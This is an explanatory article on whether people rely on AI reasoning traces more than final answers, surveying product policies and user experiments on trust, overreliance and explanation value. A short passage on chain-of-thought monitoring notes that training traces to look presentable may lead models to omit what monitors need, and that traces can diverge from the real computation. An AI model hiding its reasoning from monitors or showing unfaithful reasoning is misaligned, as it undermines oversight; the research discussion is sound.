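# When people rely on an AI model's reasoning more than on its answer, and what this means for explanation design

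## What users see, and what it means to rely on it

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now commonly generate reasoning before they answer. Depending on the product, users see all of this reasoning, a shortened version, or none. The usual argument for showing it is transparency, because users who can follow the steps should be better able to notice a wrong one. Experimenters have only recently begun to test whether people use the reasoning this way and whether it influences their judgments more than the answer does, and both questions remain open.

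A worked example in Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, has all the parts in view. The question asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, that is, the largest whole number that divides both. Above the reply stands a block of reasoning that applies Euclid's algorithm:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Below it comes the reply, which gives the greatest common divisor as 21.

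The method works because any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide the remainder, 147. So 462 and 147 have the same greatest common divisor as the original pair, and the argument repeats until the remainder is zero. One reader can check every line while another just copies down 21, but both write the same number, so what they wrote doesn't show which part of the screen they used. The reasoning also ends by stating 21, so someone who read only the reasoning would still have seen the answer.

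### The kinds of text on the screen

The final answer is the conclusion, verdict or recommendation that the system gives, which here is 21. It is often only part of the reply. In one version of Anthropic's example, the reply goes through Euclid's algorithm again, so the user sees reasoning both above the reply and within it.

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer, shown to the user in full. A language model generates one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so the trace becomes part of the input to the answer. According to Anthropic, Claude uses its traces to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. The traces are meant to improve the answer, and nobody edits them for a reader. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of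 reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, shown to users in place of the original. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary and the answering model never receives it, so the summary cannot have contributed to the answer, though the trace may have. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, someone writing for the Gemini team called Google's summaries "purely cosmetic" in this sense.

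A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a model writes after the answer has been produced, and it need not come from the model that answered. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment on science and mathematics problems that took answers and traces from DeepSeek R1 and had DeepSeek V3 argue that each answer was correct. For a separate group of participants, V3 wrote a two-sided explanation, which argues both for and against the answer. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the summaries. Participants could therefore read fluent reasons for R1's answer that R1 had not written.

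### What the main products show

Of the four companies in the table below, only DeepSeek lets users of its hosted models read the full trace. The entries describe the API, the interface that outside software uses to call the model. They come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides, Google's *Gemini thinking* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, as they stood between August and November 2026.

| Company and models | What arrives by default | What a developer can switch on | Full trace |
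|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | Final answer | Reasoning summary | Not available |
| Anthropic, newest Claude models | Final answer, with an empty reasoning field | Reasoning summary | Not available |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | Final answer | Reasoning summary | Not available |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Reasoning trace and final answer | Nothing further; a developer can turn reasoning off | In its own field, beside the answer |

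These settings are for developers, and users see whatever the app's maker decides to show them. Chat apps may display more than the API defaults suggest. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT typically puts its reasoning in a drop-down that users can open. For agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, Anthropic is testing a setting that hides the reasoning and shows short progress notes instead. One sample note says that a login routine never refreshes an expired token and names the file the agent is about to change. The model writes these notes, unlike its reasoning trace, for the person watching.

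The companies' reasons for these choices differ considerably. In September 2024 OpenAI argued that hiding the chain of thought (the industry's usual name for the trace) gave it a chance to monitor its models. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a newsletter essay from Asimov Addendum, explains why. If the public could read the trace, OpenAI would have an incentive to train it to look presentable, and the model might then learn to leave out the material a monitor needs. Without that training, though, the trace may contain unsafe content. The essay also describes a commercial motive, which is that rivals can use visible traces for distillation, or training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's output. OpenAI still cites distillation in its current guide, but to justify a narrower rule, under which the API discards stored reasoning when a developer moves a conversation to another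 model family or another organisation's account.

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for summarising but does not specify the misuse. It says it returns no reasoning by default so that the reply starts to arrive sooner. On several recent models, a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply may also be refused. Google presents its summaries as an insight into the model's process and as a debugging aid, because a developer who gets an unexpected result can look at how the model broke down the task. The reply in *Massive Regression* gave a plainer product reason, that very few users of the Gemini app read the thoughts or ever will.

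DeepSeek took the opposite approach to copying and, in an earlier API guide, invited users to "view, display, and distill" the trace. According to Asimov Addendum, R1's full display became popular and put pressure on Western developers to open up their own traces. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks those who host these models to return the raw trace by default, which its own hosted models do not do.

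This reasoning addresses developers' problems with monitoring, competition, speed and debugging, and hardly any of it concerns an ordinary user deciding whether to accept an answer. Current practice is therefore weak evidence about what helps users. It also limits what researchers can study. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 because closed models do not release their traces. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the groups that saw an answer alone or an answer with a summary, but had to switch to gpt-oss-20b for the group that saw a full trace. Findings about full traces therefore come from open models, while customers of the three other companies in the table get a summary at most.

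### Trust, reliance and faithfulness

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long distinguished what a person feels about a system from what the person does with it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) restates this distinction for chatbots, defining trust as an attitude under uncertainty and reliance as a choice of behaviour. The screen with the greatest common divisor gives an example of each.

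- Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A student gives the chatbot six out of seven for dependability.
- Reliance is what a person does with the system's output, as their decisions show. The student copies 21 into the homework.
- Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong. The model stops after the first line of the algorithm and answers 147, and the student copies that.
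- Appropriate reliance is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The student copies 21 on one occasion and refuses 147 on another.
- Faithfulness is how well the stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. A model that picked up 21 from a hint in the question, and then generated Euclid's three lines to match, would display correct but unfaithful reasoning.

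Users' behaviour is a poor guide to their attitude. Biswas and Lin classified users' next messages in 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, and counted a user as accepting an answer if the user carried on. They warn that such labels record visible behaviour and don't show whether users trusted the answer. A person may carry on because the answer convinced them, because they checked it somewhere else, or because they had stopped caring. They also cite *Mata v. Avianca*, the American case in which a court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented. The lawyers clearly overrelied on the system, and this would be true even if they had given it a low score on a questionnaire.

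Researchers can't observe appropriate reliance in a single decision, or with a system that never errs. If nearly every answer is right, a person who accepts everything seems to have good judgment. Palod and colleagues therefore showed each participant eight problems, four with a correct answer from the AI and four with a wrong one, and paid 25 cents each time the participant correctly judged whether the answer was right. The payment gave people some reason to weigh the answer before accepting it.

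Papers do not always keep the words apart. The same authors call their main measure "false trust", although they compute it from judgments and not from attitudes:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

An overreliance rate also counts the wrong answers a person accepted, but divides by the number of wrong answers they saw. Suppose a participant accepts five of the eight answers, and two of those five are wrong. False trust is 2/5, or 40%. Four of the eight answers are wrong, so the overreliance rate is 2/4, or 50%. For someone who accepts all eight, false trust is 50% and overreliance is 100%. The two rates can move in opposite directions, so an explanation reported to have "reduced false trust" may still have led people to accept more wrong answers. For example, if an explanation takes a person from accepting one right and one wrong answer to accepting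 four right and two wrong, false trust falls from 50% to 33% while overreliance doubles from 25% to 50%.

A reasoning trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, regardless of how it affects the reader. A model can reach a right answer one way and display another, and researchers have documented traces that diverge from the computation behind the answer. When users see a summary of the trace, the summary may also be inaccurate. Asimov Addendum complained that outsiders had no tools for checking even whether a summary matched its trace. Fernandes and colleagues set faithfulness aside in their study, arguing that a trace shapes a user's thinking whether or not it is accurate about the model. That is reasonable for measuring influence, but it leaves open whether the influence is good.

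### Three claims that sound alike

The statement that people rely on a model's reasoning more than on its answer can slide between three different claims:

1. People say that the reasoning is more useful than the answer.
2. People's decisions follow the reasoning more than the answer.
3. The reasoning in fact carries more information than the answer.

Ratings record how useful people say the reasoning is, which can differ from how much it influences them. Fernandes and colleagues, for example, asked participants who saw reasoning how useful they had found it for solving each problem. But a student may call the three lines of Euclid the best part of the screen and still copy a number that they would have copied without them. People may also be influenced by reasoning they rate as unhelpful. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated traces and summaries as the least helpful material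 for understanding how the model had reached its answer, yet those who saw full traces accepted more of the answers than those who saw no explanation. This mismatch is only suggestive, because the rating concerned insight into the model rather than help with the decision.

Relying on a model's reasoning means letting it affect a decision, which is harder to test for than to ask about in a questionnaire. An experimenter has to observe decisions in cases where the reasoning and the answer can have separate effects. If both point to 21, we can't tell which one a student who writes 21 relied on.

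Reasoning carries information to the extent that it would help a careful reader with unlimited time tell right answers from wrong ones better than the answer alone would. This depends only on the text and the truth, so in principle it could be settled without asking any user. The reasoning for Euclid's algorithm carries information because such a reader could find a slip in any line. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, the question is the capital of France. The reasoning summary describes the question as straightforward and Paris as a well-known fact, mentions the option of adding a hint of the city's charm, and ends with a plan for a brief reply. A user may find this reassuring and accept the answer more readily, but it adds no grounds for believing the answer.

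Information on the screen can also have no effect, as when a trace shows a multiplication error but the reader skips to the last line. Favourable attitudes may also rise without any gain in results, as in Fernandes and colleagues' study, where summaries raised trust but did not change performance.

Designers need to consider both whether the reasoning influences people's decisions and whether it is informative. Reasoning that sways people and helps them detect errors is worth displaying prominently. If it sways them but carries little information, displaying it prominently does harm, however highly users rate it. If it is informative but people ignore it, it needs work on its length, its layout or when it appears.

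## How to tell whether the reasoning or the answer moved someone

An experimenter can separate the influence of the reasoning from that of the answer in three ways: showing only one of them, making them point to different conclusions, or showing them one after the other and asking for a decision each time. Reasoning usually contains the answer, which complicates all three methods.

### Removing one part

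A complete removal experiment has four groups. One sees only the question, and the other three also see the answer, the reasoning, or both. The question-only group is easy to overlook, but it shows whether people can do the task unaided. If they can, neither the answer nor the reasoning will make much difference.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) report an experiment of this form. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a simple classifier that labeled 87% of the reviews correctly. Its explanation was a heatmap shading the ten words that had counted most toward its verdict. People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the heatmap alone helped slightly. Accuracy rose to 61.9% when people saw the verdict without the heatmap, and to 72.5%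 when they saw both.

The verdict added 10.8 points to the bare review, and the heatmap added 10.6 points to the verdict. But the heatmap did far less on its own than beside the verdict, so these similar figures don't mean the two had about the same influence. One likely reason the heatmap did less alone is that its shading showed which words mattered but not whether they pointed to a genuine or a fake review. Lai and Tan deliberately left out the direction because it would have revealed the verdict. Each part's contribution depends on what else is on the screen, so removing a part gives a separate figure for each case rather than a single weight.

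Removing the explanation also gives participants less to look at. To check for this, Lai and Tan gave another group the verdict with randomly shaded words. These participants followed the classifier 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those who saw the real heatmap, but this was still significantly more often than participants who saw the verdict alone. Some of an explanation's effect therefore comes from its presence rather than its content. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the no-explanation group instead read a text that only restated the system's verdict and its certainty.

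When Warren and colleagues asked people in pilot sessions whether a claim was true, people often read the source documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a five-minute limit. The change was sensible, but it means that the weight people give to an explanation depends partly on the question the experimenter chose.

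Many studies don't include a group that sees reasoning without an answer. Palod and colleagues, for instance, compared an answer alone with an answer accompanied by various explanations. This kind of comparison measures what reasoning adds to an answer, but can't establish which of the two influences people more.

### Setting the reasoning against the answer

An experimenter can compare the effects of the reasoning and the answer directly by varying them independently. In an invented example, people choose between options A and B with the help of an AI system. The system's answer is A or B, its reasoning supports A or B, and each person is randomly assigned to see one of the four combinations. The table gives the share of people who choose A.

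| Invented figures | Answer favours A | Answer favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning favours A | 90% | 40% |
| Reasoning favours B | 55% | 8% |

Flipping the answer from B to A raises the share by 90 − 40 = 50 points when the reasoning favours A, and by 55 − 8 = 47 points when it favours B. The average is (50 + 47) / 2 = 48.5 points.

Changing the reasoning from B to A raises it by 90 − 55 = 35 points when the answer favours A, and by 40 − 8 = 32 points when the answer favours B. The average is (35 + 32) / 2 = 33.5 points.

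The answer has a larger effect than the reasoning, by 15 points (48.5 − 33.5). This equals the difference between the two cells in which answer and reasoning conflict (55 − 40), because the other two cells cancel out. Where answer and reasoning agree, flipping both together moves the share by 82 points (90 − 8), which is the sum of the two effects. Those two cells alone are not enough to work out how much of the 82 is due to the answer and how much to the reasoning. Records of ordinary use have the same limitation whenever the reasoning supports the answer it comes with.

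Averages work well here because the answer matters about equally whichever answer the reasoning supports. In real data, the answer's effect can depend more on the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, ran this design with small language models as the readers instead of people. Each model read a school mathematics problem with a worked solution. The reasoning was either correct or corrupted, and the last line stated either the right answer or a wrong one. A model with 3 billion parameters gave the right answer 100% of the time when both parts were right, 95% when only the answer line was right, 40% when only the reasoning was, and 2% when neither was. By the arithmetic above, a right answer line raised accuracy by an average of 76.5 percentage points, and correct reasoning raised it by 21.5. But correct reasoning added only 5 points when the answer line was right, compared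 with 38 when it was wrong. Garcia compares the answer line's effect with only the 5-point difference, which understates the influence of the reasoning, although the answer line matters more either way.

I would not carry that result over to people, or even to larger models.

In a related test, a model with 32 billion parameters followed a wrong answer line only 1% of the time. But the experiment also shows that researchers who corrupt the end of the reasoning may be corrupting the answer instead. Corrupting the last third of a solution cut the small model's accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended with a sentence stating the answer, and by only 4 points after Garcia removed that sentence.

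Experiments with people more often vary how good the reasoning is than which answer it supports. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) combined right and wrong verdicts on moral scenarios with reasoning that was either clean or contained an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of the 800 participants saw a single item, so nobody could learn from one flawed example to look for flaws in the next. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the answer fixed and changed only the rationale. One flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still concluded, correctly, that the city is not on the West Coast. These designs can show whether flaws in the reasoning matter to people, but not whether the reasoning matters more than the answer, because a bad argument for one answer doesn't support the other.

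A drawback of outright conflict between the rationale and the answer is that people notice it. Some participants in the Miami experiment reported that the mismatch made them wary, and a wary person may ignore both and rely on their own opinion. Suppose that half of the people in the invented example would choose A without help. If many of them ignored both the rationale and the answer, the 55% and the 40% would both move towards 50%, and the answer's lead would shrink. A small lead could then mean either that the two had about equal influence or that people had ignored both. A question-only group helps here too, because it shows what people choose without help.

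### Recording changes of mind

Comparing groups gives averages and doesn't identify the individuals who changed their minds. To identify them, experimenters ask each person for a decision before the AI's advice appears and again afterwards. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sorts the results by whether the person's first decision or the AI's advice was right. Switching from a wrong decision to correct advice is positive reliance on the AI, and switching from a correct decision to wrong advice is negative reliance on it. Keeping one's first decision is positive self-reliance if the advice was wrong and negative self-reliance if it was right.

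In that study, participants who got an explanation saw it together with the advice, so either could have caused a switch. To separate the two effects within one person, a study can have her decide alone, decide again after seeing the answer, and decide a third time after seeing the reasoning. If she switches after seeing the answer and the reasoning changes nothing, the answer moved her. Half of the participants need to see the reasoning before the answer, because whichever comes first leaves fewer people for the other to persuade.

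A person who already agrees with the AI has no reason to switch answers, though a confidence rating may reveal a change. Asking for an initial decision also changes the situation being studied. People may defend a view they have committed to, and chatbot users often see the reply before they have formed a view. Palod and colleagues asked for an initial answer only from participants who said they knew it immediately, so there is no initial answer from the others to show whether they changed their minds.

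### Why "reasoning only" is rarely free of an answer

The main confound in all of these designs is leakage, which happens when readers can tell the answer from the reasoning even if the answer itself is hidden. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a quiz question that asks in which Spanish-speaking North American country you can get a great cup of coffee. The options are Mildred's coffee shop, Mexico, diner, kitchen and canteen. The explanation calls Mexico one of the largest coffee producers, so a reader can pick Mexico without having seen the question.

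To measure how often explanations give away the answer, researchers showed people the options and the explanation but not the question, and let them say they couldn't tell. People found the right answer for 43% of the explanations from the CoS-E collection and 78% of those from ECQA, a later and more careful collection. It is not surprising that the better explanations gave away the answer more often, since each was meant to cover why one option is right and the others are wrong.

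One of the researchers also sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand. Only 141 offered any background knowledge, and 82 of those leaked the answer. The remaining 59, under 5% of the collection, were useful without giving the answer away. For a question about what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it, for example, the explanation was that air cannot stay in an object with a hole. Even with that explanation, a reader who sees "full of air" among the options has a good chance of guessing the answer.

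Leakage of the answer into the reasoning makes the reasoning look more influential than it is. In a removal experiment, the reasoning-only group may do well because of the reasons or because the reasoning contains the answer. In the invented example, reasoning that argues for B would normally end by recommending B. People in the conflict cells would then see two rival answers, and some of the 33.5 points would be due to the second answer rather than the argument for it.

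Deleting the conclusion from an explanation doesn't always hide the answer. A worked example of Euclid's algorithm without its last line still shows the answer, 21, as the latest remainder. Hiding the direction of the evidence, as Lai and Tan did, prevents this but also removes much of what makes an explanation useful. A better check is to add a group that sees only a statement of the rival answer in place of the reasoning. If "the answer is B" moves people as far as a full argument for B, the argument contributed nothing.

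Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. To adjust for leakage, they calculated this gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that don't, then averaged the two with equal weight. Using a language model as the observer, they estimated that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E and 97% in e-SNLI, a collection about whether one sentence follows from another. At 97%, three explanations in every hundred determine half of the adjusted score. The 85% is about twice the rate at which people guessed the answer from CoS-E explanations, so the amount of leakage depends on the reader and the test. Leakage is a problem for the experiment, but an explanation that makes the answer obvious may still serve the user well.

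### What an explanation is worth

All of these designs measure influence, which even random shading can have. Decision theory separately defines an explanation's value by how much it could improve a decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, illustrate the idea with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 50, being caught in the rain without it means a loss of 100, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who knows only this should leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, since always carrying it would mean an average loss of 0.7 × 50 = 35. A perfect forecast would reduce the loss to zero, so it is worth 30 a day.

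For explanations, let R stand for the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of whatever information is in the brackets:

value of the explanation = R(what the person already has + the explanation) − R(what the person already has)

An explanation of the perfect forecast is worth nothing to someone who already has that forecast. Researchers can't observe everything a person knows, so Guo, Wu and colleagues use the person's decisions as a stand-in, reasoning that any information people use should show up in what they decide. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes that a benchmark score reflects the value of a model's output by itself, while the output's value to a user depends on what it adds to the information the user already has.

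Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker if she can see all the inputs and the model's prediction, and the explanation is computed from these alone. She could work out the explanation herself, so it doesn't let her make any decision she couldn't already have made. The same is true of a prediction computed from inputs she can see. For example, given 1071 and 462, she can find their greatest common divisor herself, so she needs neither the answer, 21, nor the three lines of Euclid's algorithm that produce it.

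Such an explanation can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal, as everyone does. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe people who take in the inputs imprecisely, such as a reader who skims a hotel review and misses the telling words, and people who form the right beliefs but choose badly. An explanation may make the relevant pattern easier to find. The proof does not cover reasoning that draws on something the person can't see, such as a document available only to the model. Such reasoning could inform even an ideal reader.

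They call the gain that real people get from an explanation its behavioural value, and measure it by giving the explanation to some people at random and comparing their results with everyone else's. In their reanalysis of the hotel reviews, the heatmap raised accuracy by 10 points and the random shading by 7. Random shading contains no information about the review, so it probably helped by leading people to follow a classifier that was usually right. With a poor classifier, the same effect would have done harm. A rise in accuracy is thus weak evidence that people used the information in the explanation. Reliance can also rise without a gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI predictions but left accuracy about the same.

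The definition is most useful before an experiment begins. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also re-examined a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, and found that nearly all of its explanations added almost no information beyond what was already in people's unaided decisions. Accuracy in that study had changed by at most two points, which researchers could have predicted from a small pilot without explanations.

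## What people do with reasoning when the answer is withheld or hidden

An explanation-only design gives people information or reasons relevant to a decision but no recommendation. With no answer to copy, they can benefit only by using the explanation. In the experiments so far, people made good use of a single relevant fact and did less well with long reasoning traces, vague rationales and highlighted words. Showing evidence for every option helped in one experiment but not in another.

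### One fact about two meals

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which contained more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one piece of nutritional knowledge, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each piece of knowledge came up in three different questions, scattered through a quiz of 24. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned.

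For some pieces of knowledge, participants answered and were then told only whether they were correct, which Gajos and Mamykina call minimal feedback. For others, they were also told the relevant fact, which the paper calls explanation feedback. For the rest, a simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant helped participants before they settled on an answer. Every participant went through all three conditions, but the assistant worked differently in each experiment. In the first (251 people), it recommended a meal and stated the fact. In the second (268 people), it did the same, but only after participants had made a choice, which they could then change. In the third (221 people), it stated the fact but did not recommend a meal.

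People who already know a lot have little room to improve, so the results are in normalised change, which divides a gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised change = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% has gained 25 of the 50 points available and scores 0.5. If accuracy falls, the loss is divided by the starting accuracy, so a drop from 50% to 25% scores −0.5. Immediate benefit is measured from the first set of questions to the second, and learning from the first to the third.

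| What the Meal Assistant gave | Immediate benefit | Same, with minimal feedback | Learning | Same, with minimal feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and fact | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Recommendation and fact, after a first choice | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Fact only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three kinds of assistance helped people significantly in the moment, but only the fact on its own led to more learning than minimal feedback. People learned about as much from it as from explanation feedback (0.320). Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

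Gajos and Mamykina interpret their results to mean that a recommendation lets people skip the reason. Someone who reads only that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates has to find the milk in one of the meals and draw the conclusion, whereas someone who also sees the recommended meal can just click on it. The idea came from research on navigation aids, in which people who saw their position on a map without turn arrows found their way as well as people with arrows, and learned more about the route. The evidence for skipping is indirect, because Gajos and Mamykina measured learning and not reading. Still, it is hard to see why people would learn less from the same fact when it appeared beside a recommendation if they had given it the same attention.

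The scores of 0.422 and 0.341 come from different experiments, so they don't show that the reason helped people more than the answer. Gajos and Mamykina tested each score only against the other conditions in its own experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid online workers. After subtracting the minimal-feedback score, the advantages are 0.174 for the recommendation with the fact, 0.281 when people chose first, and 0.264 for the fact alone. No group saw a recommendation without a fact. The study does support the conclusion that leaving out the recommendation didn't visibly worsen people's performance during the task and led to learning that the other designs did not produce.

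The Meal Assistant was also always right, although participants read that it would sometimes err. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would catch a false or irrelevant fact, or whether leaving out the recommendation reduces overreliance. The layout may also have affected the results, because green arrows pointed to the fact in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the others. People who enjoy effortful thinking, according to a short questionnaire, learned more from the fact alone than those who don't (0.388 against 0.255). With either kind of feedback, the two groups learned about equally.

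### A full trace, with the answer behind a button

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a chatbot beside each problem. One problem asks which of five statements most closely parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per problem.

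In the full-trace group, the trace appeared first, followed by a button marked "Final Answer". People could press it or solve the problem without it. The researchers hoped this delay would lead people to form their own view. A second group saw only the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning and the answer. At the end, everyone estimated how many of the ten problems they had solved.

| Group | Problems solved | Own estimate | Average overestimate |
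|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| Summary with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| Full trace, answer behind a button | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

The full-trace group solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups. It also overestimated its performance the most, although the difference was significant only in comparison with the answer-only group. All three groups gave nearly identical estimates, so the full-trace group's larger overestimate came from doing worse without lowering its estimate.

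The chatbot was right on only five of the ten problems, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored five. The full-trace group came closest to that score. In their written comments, 35% of this group said they used the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. One participant "just followed exactly what it suggested". About a fifth of the full-trace group worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning, and a tenth found the trace a burden. Some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

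It is unclear whether these people relied on the reasoning or on the answer. Their comments were almost entirely about the reasoning and rarely mentioned the button that revealed the answer. That is weak evidence that they relied on the reasoning, because one of the two questions asked for comments on "the reasoning or the answer", and reading a trace takes far longer than pressing a button. The software logged all interactions, but Fernandes and colleagues do not report how often people revealed the answer. The experiment also delayed the answer without reliably withholding it, since a trace normally reaches a conclusion and even people who never pressed the button may have known the answer.

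It is also unclear whether the length of the trace caused the lower scores. The full-trace group used a different model from the other two groups and was the only one with a button. Fernandes and colleagues picked problems on which the two models did equally well, which rules out a difference in accuracy but not in writing style or in the kinds of mistakes. They argue, plausibly, that the button should, if anything, have encouraged people to think, but the difference between the models remains. The clean comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, which used the same model, and their scores hardly differed. The study also had no group that worked unaided, so we can't tell whether the full trace left people worse off than having no help.

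The researchers then asked why people overestimated themselves. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the chatbot more than the answer-only group did, and found it more interesting and exciting to use. When the analysis included both trust and enjoyment, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. One explanation is that people may mistake fluency, or how easily a text reads, for their own understanding of the problem.

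This finding deserves less weight than its prominence in the paper suggests. Enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the difference in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups, going by the researchers' coefficients. Trust and enjoyment were closely correlated, and trust also predicted overestimation when it was the only rating in the analysis. The researchers also did not vary enjoyment experimentally, so people may have enjoyed the session more because they believed they had done well.

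### Short reasons that seldom helped

Short reasoning can fail too. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked people a question, showed them a brief rationale from a language model without the model's answer, and asked the question again. They called a rationale useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and not useful if people were wrong afterwards. If people were right both times, the researchers labelled the case unsure, because the rationale might have made no difference. Five people judged each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

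| Questions | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require combining facts) | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| OpenBookQA (multiple-choice science questions) | 15% | 55% | 30% |

The usefulness figures are low partly because, by definition, a rationale could not count as useful if people already knew the answer. Leaving out the unsure cases raises the useful share to 18 ÷ (18 + 35), or 34%, on StrategyQA, and to 22% on OpenBookQA. These figures are still lower bounds on how often a rationale corrected a mistake, because the "not useful" cases include some in which people started out right and the rationale misled them. Even so, most of the rationales that could have helped people did not.

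The examples show several ways a rationale can fail. One question was whether the former central banker Alan Greenspan had lived through at least a baker's dozen of presidents. The rationale gave his year of birth and named 14 presidencies, so the reader only had to count. Another question was whether the rapper 50 Cent gets along with Jeffrey Atkins. The correct answer is no, but according to the rationale, the two had recorded together and Atkins was known as a good friend. A third was whether the gods Apollo and Baldur have similar interests. The rationale listed the sun and the arts for Apollo and light and peace for Baldur, which a reader could use to argue for either answer.

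The models were GPT-3 and two versions of T5, which answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly. Current models make far fewer factual errors, so these percentages are out of date. A less dated finding is that greater accuracy did not mean more useful reasons. On StrategyQA, a fine-tuned T5 answered more questions correctly than GPT-3 (67% against 60%), but 44% of its rationales were not useful, compared with 26% of GPT-3's.

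Joshi and colleagues also tested whether people could apply a rationale to related questions. For instance, a rationale that gives the areas of the Moscow Kremlin and Disneyland as 68 and 85 acres lets the reader work out both that the Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland and that Disneyland is bigger. Useful rationales helped people with such questions, but rationales that were not useful often led them to change a correct answer to a wrong one. As with the meals, people could reuse what they learned from a good reason. None of the eight properties the researchers examined, such as conciseness or new information, predicted usefulness by itself. Two combinations looked more promising, conciseness with new information and correct grammar with giving away the answer, but the estimates for both were very uncertain.

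Explanations alone also did little to help Lai and Tan's participants tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Seeing the classifier's shaded words helped them less than seeing its verdict. Another group instead saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake, and did not improve significantly. Lai and Tan suspect that even the small gain from shading depended on the three practice reviews that everyone saw first. During practice, one participant noticed that a fake review was full of "my" and "I", and looked for the same pattern in later reviews.

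### Evidence for and against each option

All the explanations so far concern the model's own answer, even when it is hidden. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that AI systems instead help people examine the options they are considering. Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and lists the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision tools to be more like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI.

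Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one option. If they doubt it, the explanation gives them reasons to accept it but little help in judging the alternatives. Studies suggest that expert decision-makers instead use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options, and that good decision-makers then look for evidence for and against each. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but the survey did not test which friend would lead people to better decisions.

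Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to a test with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house, such as its age and quality of construction. The AI system calculated how strongly each feature counted for or against a price category:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, given this category) ÷ P(feature, given any other category) ]

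Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are well built but only 20% of the others are. The ratio of these percentages is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so good construction is evidence for a high price. A feature that is rarer among high-priced houses has a ratio below 1 and a negative logarithm, so it is evidence against a high price.

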